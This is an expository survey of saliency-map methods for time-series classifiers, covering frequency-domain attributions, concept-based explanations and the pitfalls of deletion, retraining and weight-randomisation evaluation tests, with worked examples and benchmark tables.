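Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, describe a classifier simple enough to understand completely. Each input is a cosine wave with a random starting point. Waves in the first class have a frequency of about 1 Hz (one cycle per second), and those in the second about 4 Hz. The network has one filter for each class. The first passes only frequencies below 2.5 Hz, and the second only frequencies above that. Each filter's output goes through a ReLU and global average pooling to give that class's score, which is high only if the wave gets through the filter.

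Suppose the input is a wave of height 1 that completes four cycles in 100 time steps. If the second filter passes it unchanged, the score for class two is 1/π, or 0.318. Apart from small effects at the edges, integrated gradients with a zero baseline divides this score as

score(t) = |x_t| / 200.

The scores add up to 0.318, as completeness requires. The map has eight equal humps, one for each peak and trough, and no step receives more than 1.6 percent of the total. If the wave starts at a different point, the humps move, so every step has the same average score over many series.

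The map does not show that frequency matters. A second model could ignore frequency and output half the average of |x_t|, a measure of the wave's height, and integrated gradients would give it the same map for the same wave. To tell the two models apart, we would have to change the input. Slowing the wave to one cycle reduces the first model's score to zero but leaves the second model's score unchanged.

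Other properties, such as wave height, cause similar problems. If two classes are waves of height 1 and height 3, the second model's maps for them have the same shape and become identical once software rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1.

A model can measure a trend by outputting the slope of the best-fitting straight line. For the series (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), the slope is 1, and gradient times input divides it into scores of −0.2, −0.2, 0, 0.4 and 1 for the five time steps. Adding 10 to every value leaves the slope at 1 but changes the scores to −2.2, −1.2, 0, 1.4 and 3. The new scores seem to show strong evidence against a rise at the start and for one at the end, although the series rises at the same rate throughout.

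If a model classifies heartbeats by the time between two beats, a good map would highlight both beats. That is a useful hint, but it doesn't show whether the model uses their spacing or their heights. If the signal between the beats is zero, a method with a zero baseline would give that stretch a score of zero, even though its length determines the class.

### Tests with one hidden property

Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, studied this problem using ten artificial datasets. They call properties such as frequency "latent features" because these properties lie behind the measured values. Each series is a sum of sine waves, as in their earlier workshop paper, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, which used series of 300 steps. In four datasets, the class depends on whether the series contains an inserted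 shape that covers a fifth of its length. In the other six, it depends on the frequency, phase shift (starting point) or amplitude of the waves, with two datasets for each property.

They trained six networks, made saliency maps with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP, and examined the weights of input-cell attention. The table shows the networks' accuracy in percent.

| Network | Shape | Frequency | Phase shift | Amplitude |
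|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85.4 | 97.5 | 51.6 | 99.8 |
| LSTM, saliency-guided training | 82.4 | 90.8 | 53.5 | 91.6 |
| LSTM, input-cell attention | 93.1 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 100 |
| Convolutional network | 62.2 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| Convolutional, saliency-guided training | 87.2 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 100 |
| TCN | 74.4 | 96.1 | 98.4 | 99.8 |

Schröder and colleagues report that the maps were not interpretable when a latent feature decided the class. Poor training can't explain this for frequency and amplitude, where every network was at least 90 percent accurate. It could explain the result for two of the LSTMs on phase shift, because their accuracy was close to chance and their maps could not have shown reliance on that feature.

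The scores may still have been correct despite this result. In the cosine example, integrated gradients divides the output correctly but the map is still uninformative, so calculating time scores better would not help. Schröder and colleagues consider integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and input-cell attention the best candidates for redesign.

To show that the problem also affects real data, they used vibration recordings of ball bearings from Case Western Reserve University, in which the relevant patterns are known to be latent. Three networks detected faults with 98.2, 99.3 and 99.9 percent accuracy, but a maintenance engineer could still fail to learn from a time map which vibration revealed the fault. *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-Based Fault Detection* reports a similar problem with artificial periodic series, where each method it tested had only partial success in highlighting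 what distinguishes the classes while leaving out what they share.

### From time steps to frequencies

One remedy is to keep the classifier but assign relevance to frequencies instead of time steps. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites a series of T values as a sum of T waves, each completing a whole number of cycles, k. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) attach two layers in front of a trained network. The first applies the DFT and the second reverses it, so the network receives the same series and needs no retraining. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) then carries relevance one layer further back, from the time steps to the waves. They call the combination DFT-LRP.

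Suppose wave k has size r_k and phase φ_k. Counting time steps from 0, it contributes

c_k(t) = (r_k / √T) · cos(2πkt/T + φ_k)

to the value at step t, and the contributions of all the waves add up to x_t. If LRP has given step t a relevance of R_t, each wave receives its share of that relevance, summed over the whole series:

R_k = Σ_t [ c_k(t) / x_t ] · R_t.

A four-step example shows how frequency scores differ from a time map. Suppose a model computes x_0 − x_1 + x_2 − x_3, which detects alternation and ignores the overall level. For the series (3, −1, 3, −1), its output is 8 and the time scores are 3, 1, 3 and 1. The DFT splits the series into a constant level, (1, 1, 1, 1), and an alternating wave, (2, −2, 2, −2). The level contributes 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 to the output, so the wave receives the full score of 8.

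The total relevance is the same on both axes, but dividing by x_t can give wrong scores when a value is zero. For the series (2, 0, 2, 0), the output is 4 and the two zeros have no relevance. The formula then gives the wave and the level a score of 2 each, although the model still ignores the level. This could matter for Vielhaben and colleagues, who pad their audio recordings with zeros. Kechris and colleagues avoid the division by integrating gradients with respect to the waves, which gives the correct scores of 4 and 0. They show that the two approaches are otherwise equivalent when DFT layers follow integrated gradients.

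For signals that change over time, such as speech, the short-time DFT cuts the series into windows and transforms each separately, so each score applies to one frequency in one window.

### Voices and heartbeats

The clearest demonstration uses AudioMNIST, in which 60 speakers each say the ten digits 50 times. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a convolutional network to classify the speaker's sex from the raw recordings, each 8,000 values long, and it reached 92 percent accuracy. For one recording, the time map spreads relevance fairly evenly over the loud part of the signal, while the frequency map concentrates it between 180 and 200 Hz and on the harmonics of that range, a pattern typical of female voices. A listener can understand this evidence and check it by changing the pitch of the recording.

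They also trained classifiers on individual heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database, which contains electrocardiograms from 47 people. They used frequency maps of an audio classifier and a heartbeat classifier to reveal "Clever Hans" strategies, in which a model relies on a cue that happens to correlate with the class. Frequency maps are well suited to this task when the cue is present at every time step, as background hum is.

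Using frequencies also makes it easier to choose a baseline, because zero has a clear meaning. An amplitude of zero at 50 Hz, for example, means that the series contains no 50 Hz oscillation. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, see the choice of baseline as a weakness of most explanation methods on time series.

According to *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (2026), DFT-LRP is the only method in the frameworks it reviews that explains a time series in terms of frequency, and its developers designed it for single-channel series.

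### What the analyst has to choose

The analyst has to decide in advance what kind of property to look for. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce clean-looking but misleading maps. Their method accepts any transform that is differentiable and reversible. For example, they use independent component analysis to split a brain recording into sources such as seizure activity and muscle movement. Removing the highest-scoring source changed a seizure detector's output probability by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.008 for a random source.

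The best axis also depends on the task. One comparison of several transforms on AudioMNIST used a faithfulness score for which lower is better. For recognising digits, the cepstrum, which is computed from the logarithm of the frequency spectrum, scored 0.097, compared with 0.190 for plain frequencies. For recognising the speaker's sex, plain frequencies did better, scoring 0.446 compared with 0.505 for the cepstrum.

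Comparisons between time and frequency are harder to interpret. For a network that estimates heart rate from a wristband sensor, deleting the top 3 percent of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute, while deleting the top 3 percent of time steps changed it by only 10. But a pulse concentrates most of its energy in a few frequencies, so deleting those frequencies can remove almost the whole pulse, which deleting a few time steps cannot do. Deleting random frequencies changed the estimate by 9 beats per minute, so the ranking matters. A stronger control would delete the frequencies with the most energy, regardless of their scores.

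For the short-time version, the analyst must also choose a window length. At 8,000 values per second, a window of 800 values lasts a tenth of a second and can separate frequencies about 10 Hz apart. A window of 80 values locates events ten times more precisely but separates only frequencies about 100 Hz apart, so it would blur together pitches of 120 and 190 Hz. A window with sharp edges can also hide a weak frequency behind a strong one. Smoothing the edges reduces this problem but makes neighbouring frequencies harder to separate.

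*TF-LIME* produces time-frequency maps differently, by dividing the time-frequency plane into segments and perturbing them in the style of LIME. It outperformed gradient and perturbation methods on artificial data.

### From scores to named patterns

Frequencies are abstract for many users, so other methods score concepts that a specialist would recognise. *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (2025) looks for these concepts by grouping time steps that the classifier's layers represent similarly, then scores the importance of each group. *EXCODER* (2026) translates the series into a small vocabulary of learned codes and explains a classifier of those codes. Like input-cell attention, it therefore explains a different model from one that reads the raw series.

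GRAIL, by Menadjiev and colleagues, starts from the regions that specialists already name, such as the P wave, QRS complex and T wave of a heartbeat. It works as follows:

1. Divide the series into regions, using expert annotations or an automatic search for boundaries.
2. Describe each region by a few features, such as its level, slope, spread and highest peak.
3. To remove a feature, draw a replacement value from a reference group, by default normal cases, and generate a realistic new region with that value.
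4. Restore the features in many random orders, keeping those of one region together, and average the change in the model's log-odds that each one causes.

The averages are Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players that belong to groups. The features' scores add up to their region's score, and the regions' scores add up to the total change in output.

For one premature ventricular contraction, an extra beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers, the QRS complex contributed 5.70 to the log-odds of the abnormal class, and its raised level alone accounted for 4.16 of that. A time map could have highlighted the same stretch without showing that its level mattered. The QRS complex ranked first in 31 of 40 such beats. These explanations are plausible because cardiologists also look at the QRS complex.

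To test faithfulness, Menadjiev and colleagues removed parts of the series and measured how well the scores predicted the order of the resulting changes in output, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect match. They ran the test once with GRAIL's realistic replacements and once with a simpler splice. Each cell gives GRAIL's correlation, followed by the best result among twelve other methods.

| Data | Realistic replacement | Simple replacement |
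|---|---|---|
| Artificial series | 0.872, −0.114 | −0.184, 0.568 |
| Artificial series with fixed facts | 0.921, 0.646 | 0.219, 0.385 |
| Heartbeats | 0.828, 0.662 | 0.374, 0.517 |
| Heartbeats with age and sex | 0.657, 0.463 | 0.535, 0.611 |
| Engine noise | 0.864, 0.093 | 0.048, 0.410 |
| Semiconductor sensors | 0.542, 0.113 | −0.079, 0.335 |

GRAIL won every comparison in the first column and lost every one in the second. The first test favours GRAIL because it removes evidence the same way GRAIL does, and the second favours methods that use simple replacements. On real heartbeats, eight of the twelve other methods beat GRAIL under the simple replacement, although Menadjiev and colleagues argue that it does well on them under either test. The results show that GRAIL accurately describes how the model responds to realistic changes, and that this response can differ greatly from its response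 to crude ones.

The named features also don't always capture the evidence. GRAIL assigns any detail they miss to an extra, unnamed feature for each region. With the default generator, the named features received only 18 percent of the total attribution on the engine recordings, so most of the explanation had no readable meaning. A rougher generator raised their share to about half.

GRAIL can also score evidence from outside the series. For a model that detects thickening of the heart muscle, age had the highest score for 62.5 percent of patients, ahead of every part of the heartbeat. A time map would have divided the credit among time steps and left out age. GRAIL takes about 18 seconds to explain each heartbeat, but a network trained to imitate it is roughly a thousand times faster. Menadjiev and colleagues have not yet tested whether the explanations help specialists, but they plan a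 user study.

Concepts can also cover the whole series. C-SHAP scores properties such as trend, variance and low or high frequency. These scores suit evidence that is not tied to particular time steps, but they cannot show when anything happened.

### Spikes and other local events

A frequency map has the opposite weakness. Suppose a model responds to a single spike in a series of 100 steps that are otherwise zero. The DFT represents the spike as a sum of 100 waves of equal size, so each receives 1 percent of the relevance. A time map puts all the relevance on the correct step. A time map is therefore the better choice for a loose sensor, a sudden fall in blood pressure or one abnormal heartbeat.

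Since users often don't know which kind of evidence a model relies on, Schröder and colleagues recommend starting with time maps from several methods. If the maps highlight one specific segment, the model has probably found a distinctive local shape. If the maps are hard to interpret, they recommend looking next at a counterfactual, a similar series from another class. In their experiments, drawing counterfactuals over the original series made differences in amplitude and phase shift visible. If users already have good reason to suspect a particular property, they suggest computing it first and training the classifier on the result, so that the saliency scores refer directly to that property.

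## Testing maps on real data: deletion, retraining and randomised weights

In real data such as hospital records and engine recordings, no one knows in advance which time steps matter, so researchers judge saliency maps mostly by deletion tests. The results depend on how much of the series each replacement erases, which class the series belongs to, and whether observations are removed all at once or one at a time. On one widely used hospital task, two versions of the test rank the same methods in nearly opposite orders.

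### How far each deletion reaches

Consecutive readings repeat each other, so replacing a single one removes little information. On the MIMIC-III mortality task, Leung and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with this. All three write the channel's previous value over a highlighted observation and then continue forward in time:

- END continues to the end of the series. Tonekaboni and colleagues used this rule in their hospital tests.
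- STD stops once the channel has moved more than one standard deviation away from the first overwritten value.
- STD-BAL follows the same stopping rule, but works down the ranking until it has overwritten a fixed number of observations, so every method loses the same amount of data.

Suppose a patient's heart rate is 80 at hour 30 and then 95, 97, 93, 96 and 82 over the next five hours, with a standard deviation of 10. If the map highlights the 95 at hour 31, END replaces the 18 readings from hour 31 to hour 48 with 80. STD replaces only the four readings from hour 31 to hour 34, stopping at the 82 because it differs from 95 by 13, more than one standard deviation.

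END gives an advantage to methods that highlight early steps. Marking all 28 channels at hour 2 would erase 1,316 of the 1,344 observations, whereas marking them all at hour 48 would erase only 28. Leung and colleagues found that integrated gradients (IG) picked mostly late hours in their recurrent model, which they attribute to vanishing gradients. The picks of WinIT and Dynamask were spread more evenly. The gradient methods ranked differently against FIT and the two kinds of occlusion under END than under the other two rules. WinIT came first under all three, although its drop in AUROC for 50 highlighted observations was 0.099 with END and 0.076 with STD. Results followed a similar trend for a convolutional network, which has no recurrent steps, so vanishing gradients may not be the only reason gradient methods score low here.

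Fixing the number of overwritten observations creates a different bias, because the test then removes long-lasting evidence less completely. Overwriting a 20-hour fever uses 20 of the allowed observations, whereas overwriting a brief spike uses one. Leung and colleagues recommend using several rules side by side.

Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, found a similar dependence in convolutional networks. They replaced either the individual observations with the highest scores or a whole stretch around the top score. Grad-CAM was among the best methods when they replaced individual observations but did comparatively poorly when they replaced a stretch. Training also affected the results. A little dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, improved results for individual observations, while penalties on large weights improved results for stretches on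 two datasets of engine noise. On one of these, FordA, the models differed by only about 1 percent in accuracy.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

A large change after a deletion can mean that the model has lost evidence it relied on, or that the altered series is off-distribution and the model reacts to it unpredictably. A random ranking helps to separate these explanations because it damages the series equally without using any information about the model. Löffler and colleagues tested a temporal convolutional network (TCN) on FordB, the other engine dataset, and found that a random map had a relative deletion score of 0.57. They consider this high enough to cast doubt on the scores of the real methods.

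Hooker and colleagues proposed a stricter test for image classifiers in 2019. The researcher removes the highest-ranked inputs from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. Because the training examples have the same kind of gaps as the test examples, the gaps are no longer unfamiliar to the model at test time. If accuracy still falls, the removed inputs held information that the remaining ones can't supply.

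The main objection to retraining is that it produces a different model. Suppose temperature and heart rate each reveal an infection equally well, and a hospital's model uses only temperature. A faithful map highlights temperature, but when those readings are removed, the retrained model learns to use heart rate. Its accuracy hardly falls, so the correct map fails the test. The gaps can also reveal the class. If a map highlights early hours for patients who died and late hours for survivors, the new model can predict the outcome from the position of the gaps. Retraining therefore measures how much class information the selection removes from the data. This is useful to an engineer deciding which sensors to keep, but explaining a particular prediction requires knowing what the existing model did. The retraining test that favoured TimeSliver, described earlier, has the same limitation.

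Turbé and colleagues used a compromise in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023). According to *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), they added altered series to the classifier's training data so that the altered series in the test would be more like what it was trained on. The map is then computed and tested on the same model, but this approach, like input-cell attention, requires training a new model.

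### When only one class reacts

Baer and colleagues found that a deletion test can work for one class and fail for another in the same dataset. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on four datasets: FordA, FordB, sensor readings from semiconductor wafers, and the electricity use of seven types of household device. For each of five saliency methods, they replaced up to half of every series in small steps, once starting with the most relevant observations and once with the least relevant. The degradation score is the average gap between the two runs:

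DS = (1/m) · Σ_i (p_least,i − p_most,i).

Here m is the number of steps, and p_least,i and p_most,i are the probabilities of the class after i steps in each order. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means the order made no difference. Both runs replace the same number of observations, so part of the damage that any replacement would cause cancels out.

To expose differences between classes, they subtract a penalty:

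adjusted DS = mean DS − α · Δ,

where Δ is half the average absolute difference between the scores of two classes, and α, which they set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. For two classes of equal size, the adjusted score is simply the score of the worse class, so we can work out both classes' scores from the published figures. The table does this for occlusion maps of InceptionTime, with zeros as replacements.

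| Data | Mean score | Adjusted score | Scores of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 and −0.001 |
| FordB | 0.103 | 0.015 | 0.191 and 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.278 | 0.016 | 0.540 and 0.016 |
| Household devices | 0.269 | 0.162 | seven classes |

The benchmark score for FordA would be 0.205, the highest mean in the study for that dataset, even though deletion order made no difference for half the series. The replacement rules with the best averages usually lost the most after the adjustment.

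Baer and colleagues suspect that classifiers associate certain replacement values with a class. If a stretch of zeros resembles class A, zeroing part of a class A series strengthens the prediction even if the map is accurate. This fits Le Nguyen and Ifrim's earlier finding that most of their classifiers confidently assigned an all-zero series to one class. Baer and colleagues also cite an older study of 16 replacement rules in which, for most datasets, no rule changed the predicted class of more than about 60 percent of the series. Such associations may explain this result too.

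The adjustment shows the imbalance but not its cause, which could be that one class has worse maps or that the test gives good maps low scores. The follow-up study with planted patterns by Baer and colleagues, described earlier, suggests that the test is at least partly responsible. In six of its eight datasets, the deletion score favoured the class with the lower or shorter pattern, although the maps usually located that pattern less well. For a ResNet trained to distinguish sine waves of two heights, the occlusion maps had a corrected AUPRC of 0.31 for the lower wave and 0.68 for the higher one, but their deletion scores were 0.56 and 0.23 when zeros replaced the deleted values. Across datasets and classes, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

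The penalty can also lower a good method's score because of the task. If one class means that a machine has no fault, series in that class may contain nothing whose removal would change the prediction. Even a perfect map would then score about zero for that class.

### Deletions that cancel out

A deletion test can also miss important observations when their effects cancel. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 0.6, with a fever adding 0.3 and a normal blood pressure subtracting 0.3. Deleting both together leaves the risk at 0.6, as if neither mattered. Deleting the fever first lowers the risk to 0.3, and then deleting the blood pressure raises it back to 0.6, so the absolute changes add up to 0.6.

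Jang and colleagues designed cumulative prediction difference (CPD) to count changes in this way:

CPD = Σ_(k=0)^(K−1) ‖F(x_k) − F(x_(k+1))‖₁.

Here x_k is the series after removing the k observations with the largest absolute scores, F gives every class's probability, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute changes across classes. If a two-class model outputs both probabilities, every change counts twice and the example scores 1.2. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) uses the same formula but removes the lowest-ranked observations first, so a lower value is better.

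Jang and colleagues demonstrate the problem by sorting IG scores for the mortality task in two ways. When they sorted by absolute size and replaced the top 10 percent together, 97.4 percent of the predictions stayed the same. When they kept the signs, so that all the deletions pushed the prediction in the same direction, only 85.5 percent stayed the same. The figure for the learned-mask method Extrmask was 93.0 percent, so IG moved from behind Extrmask to ahead of it although its scores had not changed. Sorting by absolute size does best on CPD, with 0.342 against 0.248 for the signed version and 0.204 for Extrmask.

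The gap was even wider for a convolutional network. When 20 percent of the observations were replaced together, 58 percent of the predictions stayed the same for ContraLSP, another learned mask, and 91 percent for IG. But ContraLSP's CPD was 0.132, compared with 0.925 for IG. On the recurrent model, replacing the observations that the masks ranked lowest could still shift the prediction considerably, which gave these methods poor CPP values. Jang and colleagues conclude that the masks tend to give zero importance to evidence against the prediction. This is expected from a search for the smallest set of observations that preserves the prediction.

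Deleting positive and negative observations alternately inflates CPD, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose four observations add 2, 2, −2 and −2 to the input to a sigmoid, so the predicted probability is 0.5. The table shows how the probability changes when the observations are deleted in two different orders.

| Order of deletion | Probability | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive, then both negative | 0.50, 0.12, 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | 0.96 |
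| Alternating | 0.50, 0.12, 0.50, 0.12, 0.50 | 1.52 |

Both orders delete the same four observations, but the alternating order keeps returning the prediction to 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest. Jang and colleagues therefore ask users of signed methods not to arrange observations by sign. This rules out deliberate manipulation, but a ranking can still alternate by chance. CPD also counts every change in the prediction as a success, so a prediction that swings back and forth because the inputs have become unrealistic gets a high score.

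### Opposite rankings on the same hospital task

Leung et al. and Jang et al. both explained a one-layer GRU with 200 hidden units that predicts deaths in MIMIC-III. Both deleted each patient's 50 highest-ranked observations. Higher values are better in both columns.

| Method | Drop in AUROC, END rule | CPD, zeros |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 0.099 | 0.020 |
| Dynamask | 0.082 | 0.052 |
| FIT | 0.073 | 0.015 |
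| Feature occlusion | 0.067 | 0.016 |
| Augmented feature occlusion | 0.066 | 0.120 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.021 | 0.142 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.021 | 0.327 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.020 | 0.342 |

The rank correlation between the columns is about −0.8. Chance can't explain this, since the largest reported uncertainties are 0.008 in the first column and 0.021 in the second. But the two set-ups differ in several ways.

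AUROC depends on which patients died, while CPD uses only the model's output. If a deletion halved every patient's predicted risk, the patients would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would not change, but CPD would rise. If the model had learned a misleading pattern, deleting it could improve the AUROC.

The END rule also lets one pick erase many hours, which hurts IG because IG picks late hours. In the CPD test, each pick erases only one observation. Late picks may even help IG in that test, because a sudden zero in the last hours passes through few hidden-state updates before it reaches the output.

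The replacement value probably favours IG as well, because IG measures contributions relative to an all-zero series and the CPD test replaces observations with zeros. WinIT estimates how the prediction changes when plausible values replace a whole stretch of the series, which is closer to the END rule.

The data also differ. Jang and colleagues use 32 channels instead of 28 and fill missing entries with a constant, whereas Leung and colleagues follow the original procedure of carrying the last value forward. If the constant is zero, deleting a missing entry changes nothing. IG scores these entries exactly zero and so never selects them for deletion, but other methods might.

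Jang and colleagues also tested the same recurrent model by replacing the top 20 percent of observations with zeros all at once, so that effects could cancel. The share of unchanged predictions, where lower is better, was 97.4 percent for both IG and Dynamask, 98.9 percent for WinIT and 99.1 percent for FIT. WinIT and FIT therefore trailed IG even when the changes were not counted one by one. Cancellation can explain the gap between IG and Dynamask, which appears only under CPD. For WinIT and FIT, the reach of each deletion, the replacement value and the data are more likely causes.

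Neither column shows that one method is better on MIMIC-III in general, and the reversal doesn't mean that the maps are arbitrary. IG is good at finding single readings that change this model's output when replaced with zero. WinIT is good at finding time steps where freezing a channel from then on makes the model worse at distinguishing patients who die from those who survive. The second test is probably more useful to a clinician who wants to know when a deterioration began, and the first to an engineer worried about a sensor that drops to zero. Finding the exact cause of the reversal would require running both tests on one trained model and changing one factor at a time.

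### Randomising the weights

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for image classifiers in 2018, and Löffler and colleagues adapted it to time series. In the adapted version, the researcher randomises the layers one after another, from output to input, and compares each new map with the original.

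In experiments on convolutional networks, maps from plain gradients, IG, LIME and KernelSHAP changed when the weights were randomised, as they should. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, often stayed similar. These maps may highlight patterns that random filters would also pick out.

Mercier and colleagues found the same weakness in guided backpropagation when they tested it on a one-dimensional AlexNet trained on pen movements. The guided backpropagation maps stayed close to the originals when only the upper layers were randomised, whereas the other methods' rank correlation with their original maps fell by 0.5 or more. Randomising the first layer was enough to make every method's maps unrelated to the originals.

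They also trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorised the training series almost perfectly but failed on new ones, and its maps correlated at only 0.05 to 0.2 with those of the network trained on the true labels. In one example from a different dataset, IG still highlighted an anomalous spike after training on shuffled labels. This may not be an error, because a network that memorises series has to tell them apart, and a spike makes that easier.

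Passing the check is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because randomly generated maps also differ from each other and so pass. Failing it is not conclusive either, because the result depends on the distribution of the data, as Yona and Greenfeld showed in 2021 (cited by Löffler and colleagues). If a series is flat except for one burst, even a network with random weights will respond mainly to the burst. Its map will then resemble the trained network's map, and both may be faithful.

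### Agreement between methods and stability

Without a known answer, people often trust a time step more if several methods highlight it. Mercier and colleagues measured this agreement by correlating the methods' scores and by comparing the top 10 percent of observations. Feature ablation and feature permutation agreed closely, while KernelSHAP and Dynamask differed from all the other methods. But ablation and permutation also gave identical results to four decimal places in the stability test on all six datasets, so in this experiment they hardly count as independent evidence. The same applies to epsilon-LRP and gradient times input in many networks. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because one method may measure sensitivity and another the effect of removal, and both may be right.

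Researchers test stability by changing the input very slightly and measuring how much the map changes. In Mercier and colleagues' results, lower values mean more stable maps.

| Method | Range over six datasets |
|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| Plain gradient | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.14 to 1.56 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.22 to 1.09 |

Dynamask's perfect result comes from its nearly binary scores, which a tiny change to the input rarely flips. A map that was the same for every input would be just as stable. LIME and KernelSHAP draw random samples, so part of their instability may be sampling noise that would appear even with an unchanged input. Löffler and colleagues used KernelSHAP to score groups of neighbouring steps instead of single ones and found its maps relatively robust.

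A faithful map can also be unstable. If the largest-value detector receives the input (0, 5, 0, 0, 4.99, 0), IG assigns all the credit to step 2. Raising step 5 by 0.02 moves all the credit to step 5, although the alarm probability hardly changes. The change is correct in the sense that the value in the detector's memory now comes from step 5, but a user who saw only one of the maps would be misled about how much the other spike matters.

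No method does well on all these checks. In *Don't get me wrong*, the journal version of their study, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2025) scored nine methods on six real datasets with five measures, and none was consistently ahead. In the 2022 version, the scores on different measures barely correlated with each other. Löffler and colleagues advise users to start with deletion and randomised weights, and only then to check stability and whether maps for different classes differ. For their TCN on FordB, this procedure leaves the plain gradient and LIME. However, a method that passes with one network and test may fail with another. On the same dataset, Baer and colleagues replaced deleted steps with zeros and measured degradation scores for the plain gradient of −0.02 with ResNet and −0.07 with InceptionTime. These negative scores mean that deleting the steps ranked least relevant did slightly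 more damage than deleting those ranked most relevant.

Saliency methods performed worst on recurrent networks. Löffler and colleagues also trained a bidirectional LSTM to recognise, at every time step, what a worker was doing with an electric screwdriver. It was 85 percent accurate, slightly better than the convolutional network they tried, but no saliency method worked reliably on it.

### Comparisons with expert knowledge

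Some studies compare maps with specialist knowledge. Jang and colleagues report that signed methods, including their own, highlighted lactate for a patient who died, while unsigned methods did not clearly highlight it. They note that medical research links high lactate to mortality. This link makes the signed maps more plausible, but the comparison does not show that lactate produced the model's risk estimate for this patient, which was only 0.625.

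The doctoral thesis *Robust Evaluation of Attribution Methods for Explainable Time Series Classification* presents AMEE, a framework that ranks saliency methods by how much accuracy falls when the time steps they highlight are replaced using several different rules. It measures this fall across a set of "referee" classifiers. The ranking agreed well with the known answers in artificial data and with experts' explanations in selected real datasets. In two case studies, one with motion sensors and one with video, domain experts confirmed that AMEE had identified the relevant parts of the movement.

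If several referees and an expert all rely on the same part of a movement, that part is probably informative, which is useful to someone like the physiotherapy patient in the first section. Their agreement is weaker evidence about any single classifier, because the model that graded the patient may have used something else.
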